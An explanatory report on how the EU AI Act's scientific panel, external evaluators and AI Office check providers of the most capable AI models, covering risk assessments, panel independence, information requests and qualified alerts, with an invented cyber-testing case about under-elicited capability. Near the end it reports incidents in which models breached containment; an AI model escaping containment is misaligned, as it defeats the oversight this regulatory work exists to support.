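# External checks on the most capable AI models under the EU AI Act: the scientific panel, external evaluators and the AI Office

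## What the AI Act asks of providers of the most capable models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of its articles concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the models inside those products. It places its heaviest duties on the companies that make the most capable models, which must themselves work out what large-scale harm a model could do and reduce the risk.

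Four bodies outside the company play some part in checking it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models; under Article 3(47), any mention of the Office counts as a mention of the Commission. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states, and the AI Office must inform or consult it before taking certain steps. The scientific panel consists of up to 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. External evaluators are independent organisations that test a model by arrangement with the company that made it.

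In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation intended to simplify it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, its only change to Chapter V is a new Article 56(6), on codes of practice. It did not change the articles that decide which models fall under the stricter rules (51 and 52) or the article that lists the duties (55). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full Act with the changes marked.

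### Models, providers and systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act gives no figure for how general a model must be, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a working threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations of training. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total number used in training is the usual measure of how much computing went into a model.

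The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. This applies wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers become providers as soon as they offer their models in the EU.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model at the frontier in one year can fall outside the definition two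 years later without having changed.

### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Comparing a model with the frontier takes time and can lead to disputes, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times CSET's threshold for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so in practice the duty can arise well before training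 ends.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays under the stricter rules. If the Commission learns of a model that a provider failed to notify, it may designate the model as one with systemic risk.

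The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

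In 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, worked on the assumption that these obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Their statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of that part. They warned that the 10^25 threshold had covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would cross it within a few years, most of them far from the frontier by then. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria other than computing, or at least give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

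The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. The figure is still 10^25 in the text that Osborne Clarke last updated on 30 July 2026. The threshold affects outside checks as well as companies, because each additional model with systemic risk adds a risk assessment that someone would have to read.

### The duties and their dates

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against intrusion and theft. These duties add to those that Article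 53 places on every provider of a general-purpose model, chiefly to supply technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from part of Article 53 unless they carry systemic risk.

The provider itself carries out all four duties, and Article 55 does not require anyone else to approve the assessment before release. For some high-risk AI systems, the Act requires an accredited "notified body" to examine the product before it reaches the market, but this requirement does not extend to models. The closest thing in Chapter V is the authorised representative, whom a provider based outside the EU must appoint under Article 54. Its tasks include verifying that the provider has fulfilled its obligations. If it has reason to think otherwise, it must give up its mandate and tell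 the AI Office why. But the provider chooses the representative, whose check is probably limited to the documents the provider hands over.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines took effect on that date, which the Omnibus left unchanged when it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the year before the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk (European Commission, 2026).

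### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify which risks, what tests to use or how far providers must reduce them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides this detail. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies and civil society. It has three chapters, Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security, and only the last deals with systemic risk.

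The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But following it does not create a "presumption of conformity", which would oblige regulators to start by assuming that a company following the Code is following the law. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised European standards, and providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard appears. Recital 41 of the Omnibus, in the text on EUR-Lex, confirms that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. CSET was therefore wrong to write in July 2025 that signatories would enjoy one.

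The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The published assessment of whether a code is adequate remains. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but the recital allows providers to rely on a code assessed as adequate.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The number of signatories is a poor guide to systemic risk, because many may have no model to which the safety chapter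 applies. The Commission's statement that most providers of the most advanced models have signed is more informative.

Signing the Code changes how the AI Office supervises a company, but not the company's legal duties. In guidelines quoted in the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement, the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says they will benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has more freedom to choose its own methods, but it must satisfy the Commission that they are adequate and has less certainty that they will be accepted. It also makes no commitment to write the report or bring in the external evaluators that the Code provides for, because Article 55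 mentions neither.

### One assessment from start to finish

Under the Code, each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. It then carries out a full assessment of each model at least once before release, and again when something important changes.

In a hypothetical case, a signatory has trained a new model and wants to know how much it could help someone break into computer networks. Under the signatory's Framework, a model reaches the upper cyber tier if it completes at least 50 of 100 simulated network attacks without human help. The Framework requires strong safeguards for models in that tier, including restricting access to vetted users. For models below it, ordinary filters on requests and answers are enough. The new model completes 47 of the attacks, which puts it just below the threshold.

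The assessment starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks its model might pose, and develop scenarios for each risk it identifies. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a criminal gang with little expertise uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

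Next the company analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. It tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It models how the scenarios could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The 100 simulated attacks are part of this step, and the score of 47 is one of its results.

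The company then compares the result with its risk tiers, which the Code lets it define within limits. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable, to be based on what a model can do, and to include at least one the model has not yet reached. The company must also apply a safety margin to allow for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do because they gave it poor tools or too little time. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size. In the invented case, a two-point margin puts the effective line at 48 and the model passes with ordinary filters, while a five-point margin puts it at 45 and the same model needs the strong safeguards. If the 100 attacks are treated as independent trials, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about five points, so a two-point margin would not even cover the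 noise in the test.

Even when a model scores below the threshold, Measure 4.2 obliges the company to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable. This duty arguably already applies to a model that scores 47 and is due for further training or better tools next month.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must mitigate it. It can hold the model back or restrict its release, train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or tighten security against theft. It must then repeat the assessment, starting with identifying the risks, and may go ahead only once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

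CSET sees the main safeguard in the requirement that companies fix their tiers in advance, but its claim that they therefore cannot bend them when a release is due seems a little too strong. Measure 1.3 in the Future of Life Institute edition requires signatories to keep the Framework up to date, and no rule bars them from moving a tier when they do. They must record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company that raised its cyber line from 50 to 60 the week before release would therefore leave a record, but it would not automatically be stopped. The company also chose everything else in the example: the 100 attacks, the effort put into the testing, the margin and the final judgement.

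The company records the outcome in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the reasons for release without delay. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include all test results that matter for understanding the risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the cyber case, an official could therefore start with as few as five of the hundred attempted attacks and would have to ask for more. For its most capable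 models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the old one.

The public sees only summaries of signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports, and CSET points out that signatories publish these only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

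## Who sits on the scientific panel and what it can find out

Anyone who reads only the public summary of a Model Report can't tell whether the score of 47 in the invented cyber case reflects the model's real limits or weak testing. The scientific panel can help the AI Office with questions like this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* lists the panel's tasks. Besides sending alerts, the experts help the Office develop benchmarks and other ways to evaluate models, and advise it on which models belong under the stricter rules. They also help the national authorities that supervise AI products, on request.

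Article 68 leaves the panel's size and working methods to the Commission, which set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) ("the Regulation").

### The sixty members

The Commission appoints the experts in a personal capacity, so they do not represent an employer or a government and cannot send a deputy. A term lasts two years, and the Commission can renew it. If suitable people apply, the panel should include between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. At least four fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

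In June 2025 the European Commission invited applications for all 60 places in its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence, the security of model developers and the measurement of training compute. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the appointments until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then providers' duties had applied for ten months, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in two months.

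The European Commission's list of members includes 49 people from EU and EEA countries, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU and EEA country except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. The other 11 members come from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The quota left room for only one more person from outside the EEA, which is a constraint in a field where many of the leading companies and testing organisations are American or British. But the quota depends on nationality, not on where people work. Mantas Mazeika, for example, has one of Lithuania's places and works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation.

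Most members work at universities. The others work for organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Under the Regulation, the members recommend candidates by simple majority, but the Commission makes the appointments. By late November 2026, Uuk (2026) was referring to the two men as chair and vice-chair in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

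### What independence means

Article 68 requires independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but does not define independence. Article 10 of the Regulation sets a rule about jobs and contracts. Throughout the term, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", qualified by the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

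Without the qualification, the rule could exclude a large share of academics. Makers of AI systems are providers too, so a university that runs its own chatbot for students probably counts as one, and anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription has a contract with OpenAI. The qualification requires the Commission to judge whether a particular tie could affect a member's independence. The call for applications omits it, but the Regulation is the binding text.

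Article 10 covers only the member's own ties, and only during the term. Read literally, it does not cover a job at an AI company that ended before the member applied, shares in such a company, or a contract between the company and the member's employer. The last of these probably matters most for this panel, because organisations that test models often do so by arrangement with the companies that make them. Someone at a testing organisation could therefore join the panel while their employer earned money from a provider, as long as they had no contract of their own with that provider.

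Such ties should appear in the declaration of interests that every applicant has to complete. The form covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making or advisory bodies, and research support over the past five years. It also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, patents, and the interests of spouses, parents and children. Applicants have to include research support for their research institution, so the form would reveal a grant from a provider to a member's laboratory. The examples of research support include grants, sponsorships and fellowships, but not fees for testing a model. An applicant whose employer receives such fees might have to mention them under the final question, which covers anything else that could appear to undermine the applicant's independence.

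Commission officials review each applicant's declared interests and decide whether any of them is a conflict. An interest counts as a conflict if it may compromise the person's ability to act independently, or if others could reasonably think so. The officials can then reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists "no conflicts of interest" with providers among the selection criteria, which makes the test sound stricter than it is. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission changed the conflict rules significantly between the draft and the final Regulation, so they were evidently a sensitive point in the drafting.

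Article 10 is unlikely to be an obstacle for Mazeika, even though his employer, CAIS, takes a position on AI policy. CAIS is a research organisation, and a job there is not a job with a provider unless CAIS puts an AI system of its own into service. Even then, the Commission would have to ask whether that could affect his independence. But CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) describes the organisation's mission as turning safety research into governance structures, and adds that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective". Mazeika also worked on WMDP, a benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use of AI models. If the AI Office asked the panel which benchmarks companies should use, he could end up judging one he helped to make.

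Neither interest is financial, and the panel needs evaluation experts who have built evaluations. But a company that received an unwelcome alert could easily question the main author's impartiality if that person worked for an organisation that wants stricter rules. The form asks whether applicants have represented interests or defended an opinion in the field, so the Commission can find out about such interests and give a sensitive task to someone else.

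The public can also check the declarations, which the Commission publishes with the members' biographies in a single PDF on the panel's web page. But the Commission takes technical steps to keep the forms out of search results, so readers need to know to look on that page.

### Who directs the work

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, monitors whether members follow the panel's rules, and processes requests from national authorities. Under the European Commission's Regulation, the Commission may, after consulting the chair, appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. Another provision gives the choice of rapporteur to the secretariat, but this makes little practical difference because Commission staff make the choice either way.

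The AI Office largely decides what the experts work on and has a strong say in who does it. It can't dictate their conclusions, because Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is vague enough to cover a lot.

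Under Article 7, the members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert or carry out another of the panel's tasks, without a request or permission from the AI Office.

The Commission does not pay panel members for work they start themselves, even if they spend three weeks going through public evidence about a model. It pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, though it reimburses travel within the limits of its budget. University researchers may be used to unpaid committee work, but the members best placed to start an alert are probably those whose employers willingly give them the time. An organisation that sees the panel's work as part of its own mission has the most reason to give it. The pay rule may therefore shift self-started work towards the members whose independence a company would be quickest to question.

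Members take decisions together under rules of procedure, which they adopt by simple majority. The secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them, so it can block any it dislikes. The Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules, but the Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not include any. The Advisory Forum, a body of industry, civil society and academic representatives that the Commission announced on the same day as the panel, adopted its rules on 16 November, according to Uuk. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the panel's meeting a week later, does not mention rules of procedure.

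Under the Regulation, the missing rules should cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The panel has 60 part-time members in different countries, many of whom may not answer a given email, so counting silence as consent would make it much easier for the panel to act.

### How the panel obtains documents

Article 91(3) of the Act lets the experts ask the Commission to send a company a request for information, but they cannot demand anything from the company themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, this is meant to give the panel the information it needs for its tasks, including alerts.

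In the invented cyber case, a panel member might suspect that the testers gave the model faulty tools, so that it failed attacks it could have completed. To find out, she would want the records of all 100 attempts, because the five random samples that the Code requires in a Model Report would not be enough. If faulty tools had spoilt ten attempts, a random sample of five would have a 58% chance of including none of them. Yet ten spoilt attempts could easily explain why the model scored 47, below the company's threshold of 50.

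She first needs to be a rapporteur, because only a rapporteur can make the request. If the Commission has already appointed her to lead a task on this model, she can go ahead. If she began the work on her own initiative, she may not be a rapporteur, because the Regulation does not oblige the Commission to appoint one for work that members start themselves. Read literally, this lets the Commission prevent a request by appointing nobody. That would be hard to reconcile with the Regulation's stated aim of letting the panel perform its tasks effectively, and may just be a drafting oversight.

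At least a third of the members must then authorise the request, which means 20 when the panel is full. This threshold is lower than the majority needed for a qualified alert, which makes sense because the panel should be able to ask for evidence before deciding on an accusation. The threshold also prevents one or two members from using the panel to go through a company's files on behalf of an employer. But the third is a share of all members, not just those who vote, so each member who does not reply makes the 20 harder to reach unless the rules of procedure treat silence as consent.

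The rapporteur then has to show that she could not do her task without the information, and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The second is hard to show when she has never seen the documents. She could use the arithmetic above to defend a request for all 100 records, but a request for "everything about the cyber tests" would probably fail.

The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the company's trade secrets and confidential business information. It has two weeks from the day the request is complete. It can ask the rapporteur for further justification, and the request is not complete until she supplies it. The Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask. If the Office refuses the request, it must give the panel its reasons.

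There is a good case for letting the AI Office filter the panel's requests. The records of a model's most successful attacks could be dangerous if the wrong people saw them, and companies would share less with the Office if they expected 60 outsiders to read what they sent. But the panel is most useful when the Office has missed something, and the Office would then be ruling on a request for evidence of its own mistake. The Regulation provides no appeal. However, the Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and what it decides, so the member states would at least notice a pattern of refusals.

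Even a favourable assessment doesn't guarantee that the company will get a request. The AI Office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, and under the European Commission's *Article 91* the Commission "may" then issue the request. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the company first, and it is unclear whether the two-week limit covers that time. Once sent, the request has the same force as one the Commission makes for its own purposes. It sets a deadline and states the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

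When the answer arrives, the rapporteur must declare that she will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse her access if it has grounds to foresee a risk to confidentiality or data security. Otherwise, she and the two contributors can read the documents through a secure channel for a limited time. The other 57 members cannot read them, so if the documents justified an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to vote without having seen them. It is unclear how much the rapporteur could tell the other members, since all of them have a duty of confidentiality, but the rules of procedure could settle this too.

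The procedure also has two limits that no vote can remove. First, it provides documents and information but not access to the model, so the rapporteur could study the 100 attempts but not rerun them with better tools. Rerunning them would require the Commission to order an evaluation under Article 92, for which it may appoint panel members as experts. Second, the procedure covers only information that the Commission requests from a company at the panel's prompting. The Regulation gives members no similar right to see what the AI Office already has, such as signatories' Model Reports. The Office may well show a report to a rapporteur working on a task for it, but a member preparing an alert independently can't count on that.

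The panel can also help the AI Office write its own requests, which is a less formal route. In November 2026, the European Commission reported that the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. The Regulation does not require 20 members to support this kind of help. But the AI Office decides what to ask, and the special access rules for requests under Article 91(3) do not apply to the answers.

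### Hearings

The panel can also hold thematic hearings to gather evidence for an alert or its other tasks. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may, but need not, ask the secretariat to organise it. Under the call for applications, hearings take place "in agreement with the Secretariat", so the AI Office probably has a say too.

A hearing is much easier to arrange because it needs only three members rather than 20, with no rapporteur and no proof of necessity. A member with doubts about the cyber tests could use one to question independent testers, security firms that have seen the model used in attacks, or the company itself. However, the Regulation gives the panel no power to make anyone attend or answer, and no fines apply to a misleading reply. The Commission must also publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to discussing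 trade secrets or the details of a dangerous capability. They are better suited to general questions, such as how much a model's score usually rises when testers give it better tools. The answer could help the rapporteur show why she needs the company's records.

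## How a qualified alert is made and what follows from it

Panel members who find worrying evidence in a company's documents, a hearing or public sources can try to turn it into a qualified alert. After an alert, the AI Office must decide whether to act on the model, but it may decide not to. The panel has been able to send alerts only since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

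### Two grounds for suspicion

Article 90 of the AI Act lists two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either (a) that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which would bring it under the stricter rules.

Ground (a) covers any general-purpose model, including one that nobody has classified as having systemic risk. The Act doesn't define "concrete" or "identifiable". An account of who could use a particular model, and against whom, would probably qualify, but a general worry that models are getting better at hacking presumably would not. The risk must also matter at EU level, so a danger to one firm's customers in one city is unlikely to be enough.

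Both grounds concern the model, not the quality of the company's risk assessment. Careless testing by the company in the invented cyber case would not by itself justify an alert. A panel member would also have to argue that the tests missed a dangerous capability. A company that tests a harmless model badly may still be breaking Article 55, and the panel can report this to the AI Office as ordinary advice.

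"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than proof. Suppose independent security researchers give the model better tools and run it on their own set of 100 simulated attacks. It completes 61, against 47 in the company's tests. If the two sets are equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. This result gives the panel reason to suspect that the model belongs above the company's threshold of 50, but it does not prove it, because the researchers may have picked easier attacks.

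Later steps require stronger evidence than an alert does. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures for a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, requires a prima facie finding of an infringement for interim measures, meaning that an initial review of the evidence supports the finding. The panel could rarely meet such a standard, because it has no right of its own to a company's records.

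An alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact for the provider. The panel can add any other information it considers relevant, including what it gathered on its own initiative, so an alert can rest entirely on public evidence. Giving a contact is a formality for a company like OpenAI, but it could be difficult when the provider is a small developer outside the EU that has put a capable model online and does not answer email. An alert without a contact is arguably incomplete, and the AI Office's deadline starts only with a complete alert.

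The same provision refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", even though ground (b) is meant to catch models that the Commission has not yet classified. This is probably careless drafting, because reading the phrase as a restriction would make ground (b) almost useless.

### The vote

Any member can start drafting an alert, but a simple majority of the panel's members must support it before it goes out. With 60 members, that means at least 31. A recital in the European Commission's Regulation gives the alert's "possible implications" for the provider as the reason for requiring a majority.

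Members who don't reply count against the alert, just as they count against reaching the third needed for a request for information. If only 45 members vote, the 31 votes needed would be 69% of those voting. Conflicts of interest could also increase the share required. If the Commission barred ten members from voting on a particular company, a literal reading would still require 31 votes from the remaining 50. The members with ties to a company may also be the ones who know its models best.

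The panel's rules of procedure can add "more specific procedures" for alerts, but they cannot lower the required majority. They could, for example, set a short voting deadline for urgent cases or specify who may change an alert after the vote. The AI Office must provide a secure online channel through which the panel can send, correct, modify and withdraw alerts, but the Regulation does not specify whether a correction or withdrawal needs a second vote. The channel also carries the supporting evidence, which in a cyber case might include a working method of attack.

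### Two weeks at the AI Office

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to take any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. These include requesting information, evaluating the model, and requesting that the provider reduce the risk or withdraw the model. If the Office decides against all of them, it must close the alert.

The Office has to "process" an alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* interprets this as the time for deciding whether any action is needed. That is the only practical reading, since the Office could hardly evaluate a frontier model in two weeks. Any measures that follow have no deadline. The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, and consult the Board before it evaluates a model.

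Two weeks is short, even for a first decision. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety, and they have many other tasks. But, as with the panel's requests for documents, the Office can postpone the deadline as often as it likes by asking for more information. The Regulation sets no penalty for missing it.

The provision on further questions refers to "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The drafters seem to have reused the wording of the rule on requests for information, where one rapporteur does make the request. A question from the Office might cause a delay of a few days if the lead author can answer alone, but it could take weeks if the panel has to vote on each answer.

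### Closing an alert

When the AI Office refuses to request documents for the panel, it must explain why. It must also explain to a national authority why it has turned down a request for the panel's help. The Regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert, which is odd, because an alert is more serious. The chair would surely ask for an explanation and would probably get one, but the panel has no explicit right to it.

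The AI Board may not hear about a closed alert either. The Office must tell the Board about the panel's requests for information and how it decided on them, but for alerts it must report only the measures it takes. An alert that leads to no measures could therefore remain known only to the panel and the Office.

No one has to announce that the panel has sent an alert. The secretariat publishes the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but it is unclear whether these include alerts. Even if they do, the exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests could keep many alerts unpublished. A disappointed member could publish an analysis of public evidence under her own name, but she could not reveal confidential information learned through the panel.

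The Regulation gives the panel no way to appeal when the Commission closes a case. If a business that builds products on a model complains about the model's provider, and the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the business give its views before closing the case. The panel has no equivalent right, but nothing prevents it from sending a second alert with better evidence.

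### Requests for information and evaluations

According to recital 163 of the Act, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker and provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

The first step will probably usually be a request for information. In the cyber case, the AI Office could demand the records of all 100 attempted attacks. The panel could have asked for the same records, with a rapporteur and the support of 20 members. After an alert, the Office decides what to demand, but the panel keeps a role. If the Office launches a measure, the secretariat must, in consultation with the chair, appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. The Regulation doesn't specify whether these three may read the company's answers.

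Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model to investigate its systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert" on ground (a). The words "in particular" mean that it can also do so without an alert. This power covers only models with systemic risk, so if the alert concerns an unclassified model, the Commission would have to designate it as one first. Until then, the Office could evaluate the model only to check the provider's compliance with its obligations, and only if the information it had already requested was insufficient.

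### Designation and the missing ground

The natural result of an alert on ground (b) is designation as a model with systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the small model hacks as well as the best models on the market. Training uses 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than a third of the threshold, so the presumption based on computing does not apply, and the developer has not notified the Commission. The panel could support an alert with public test results, because the European Commission lists capability evaluations among the criteria for designation.

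The Act is inconsistent about which alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under "point (a)", but does not mention point (b). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, the law firm's copy of the provision on classification, refers to designation after an alert without naming a ground. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models "that should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk, which is almost exactly ground (b). Article 52's reference to point (a) alone is therefore probably a mistake.

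The mistake has little practical effect. The Commission can treat an alert on ground (b) as information and designate the model on its own initiative, as Article 52 explicitly allows. A company that challenged the designation because the alert cited the wrong ground would have a weak case. The panel can also cite both grounds if it has evidence for both.

Ground (b) has another drafting problem. One of the two conditions in Article 51 is itself a Commission decision that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. If the text is read literally, a model can't meet that condition until the Commission has decided, and by then an alert would be pointless. Recital 163 avoids this problem by referring to "the criteria that would lead to a classification".

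Under the Regulation, the AI Office would have to close the alert if it wanted only to designate the model, because designation is not among the measures in Articles 91 to 93. It would more likely begin by requesting information about the model's training and users, which would keep the alert open.

### What the AI Office can do without an alert

An alert gives the AI Office no new powers. Even without one, the Office can demand information and evaluate a model, and the Commission can designate the model. The procedural rules of July 2026 confirm that the Commission may use its powers before it opens formal proceedings.

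The first enforcement steps followed this route. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission later confirmed that the Office had asked the companies for information about incidents in which models had breached containment, and that the panel had contributed questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

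The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no alert. The panel could still have issued one, since nobody has to publish alerts. But it seems unlikely that its members had already agreed on an alert, because when they met on 23 November they were still discussing the scope of their initial work on cyber risk, loss of control and other subjects.

An alert mainly puts pressure on the AI Office. The Office doesn't have to answer a worrying blog post or an informal email from a panel member, but it must take a decision on an alert. If the model later causes harm, the Office can't claim that nobody warned it. An alert also helps the Office justify a request for access to a model. The request must state its purpose and reasons, and a company would find it harder to call those reasons arbitrary if a majority of the panel had endorsed them.

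### An alert from start to finish

In the invented case, the company releases its model on Monday 11 January 2027. The model scored 47, so it comes with ordinary filters instead of the strong safeguards of the upper cyber tier. On 25 January the independent researchers publish their score of 61.

A panel member reads the result and spends two weeks drafting an alert with two colleagues. They choose ground (a) because the model is already classified as having systemic risk. They argue that criminals with little expertise could use the model to break into hospital networks across the EU, and that the company's tests probably missed this risk because the testers used poor tools.

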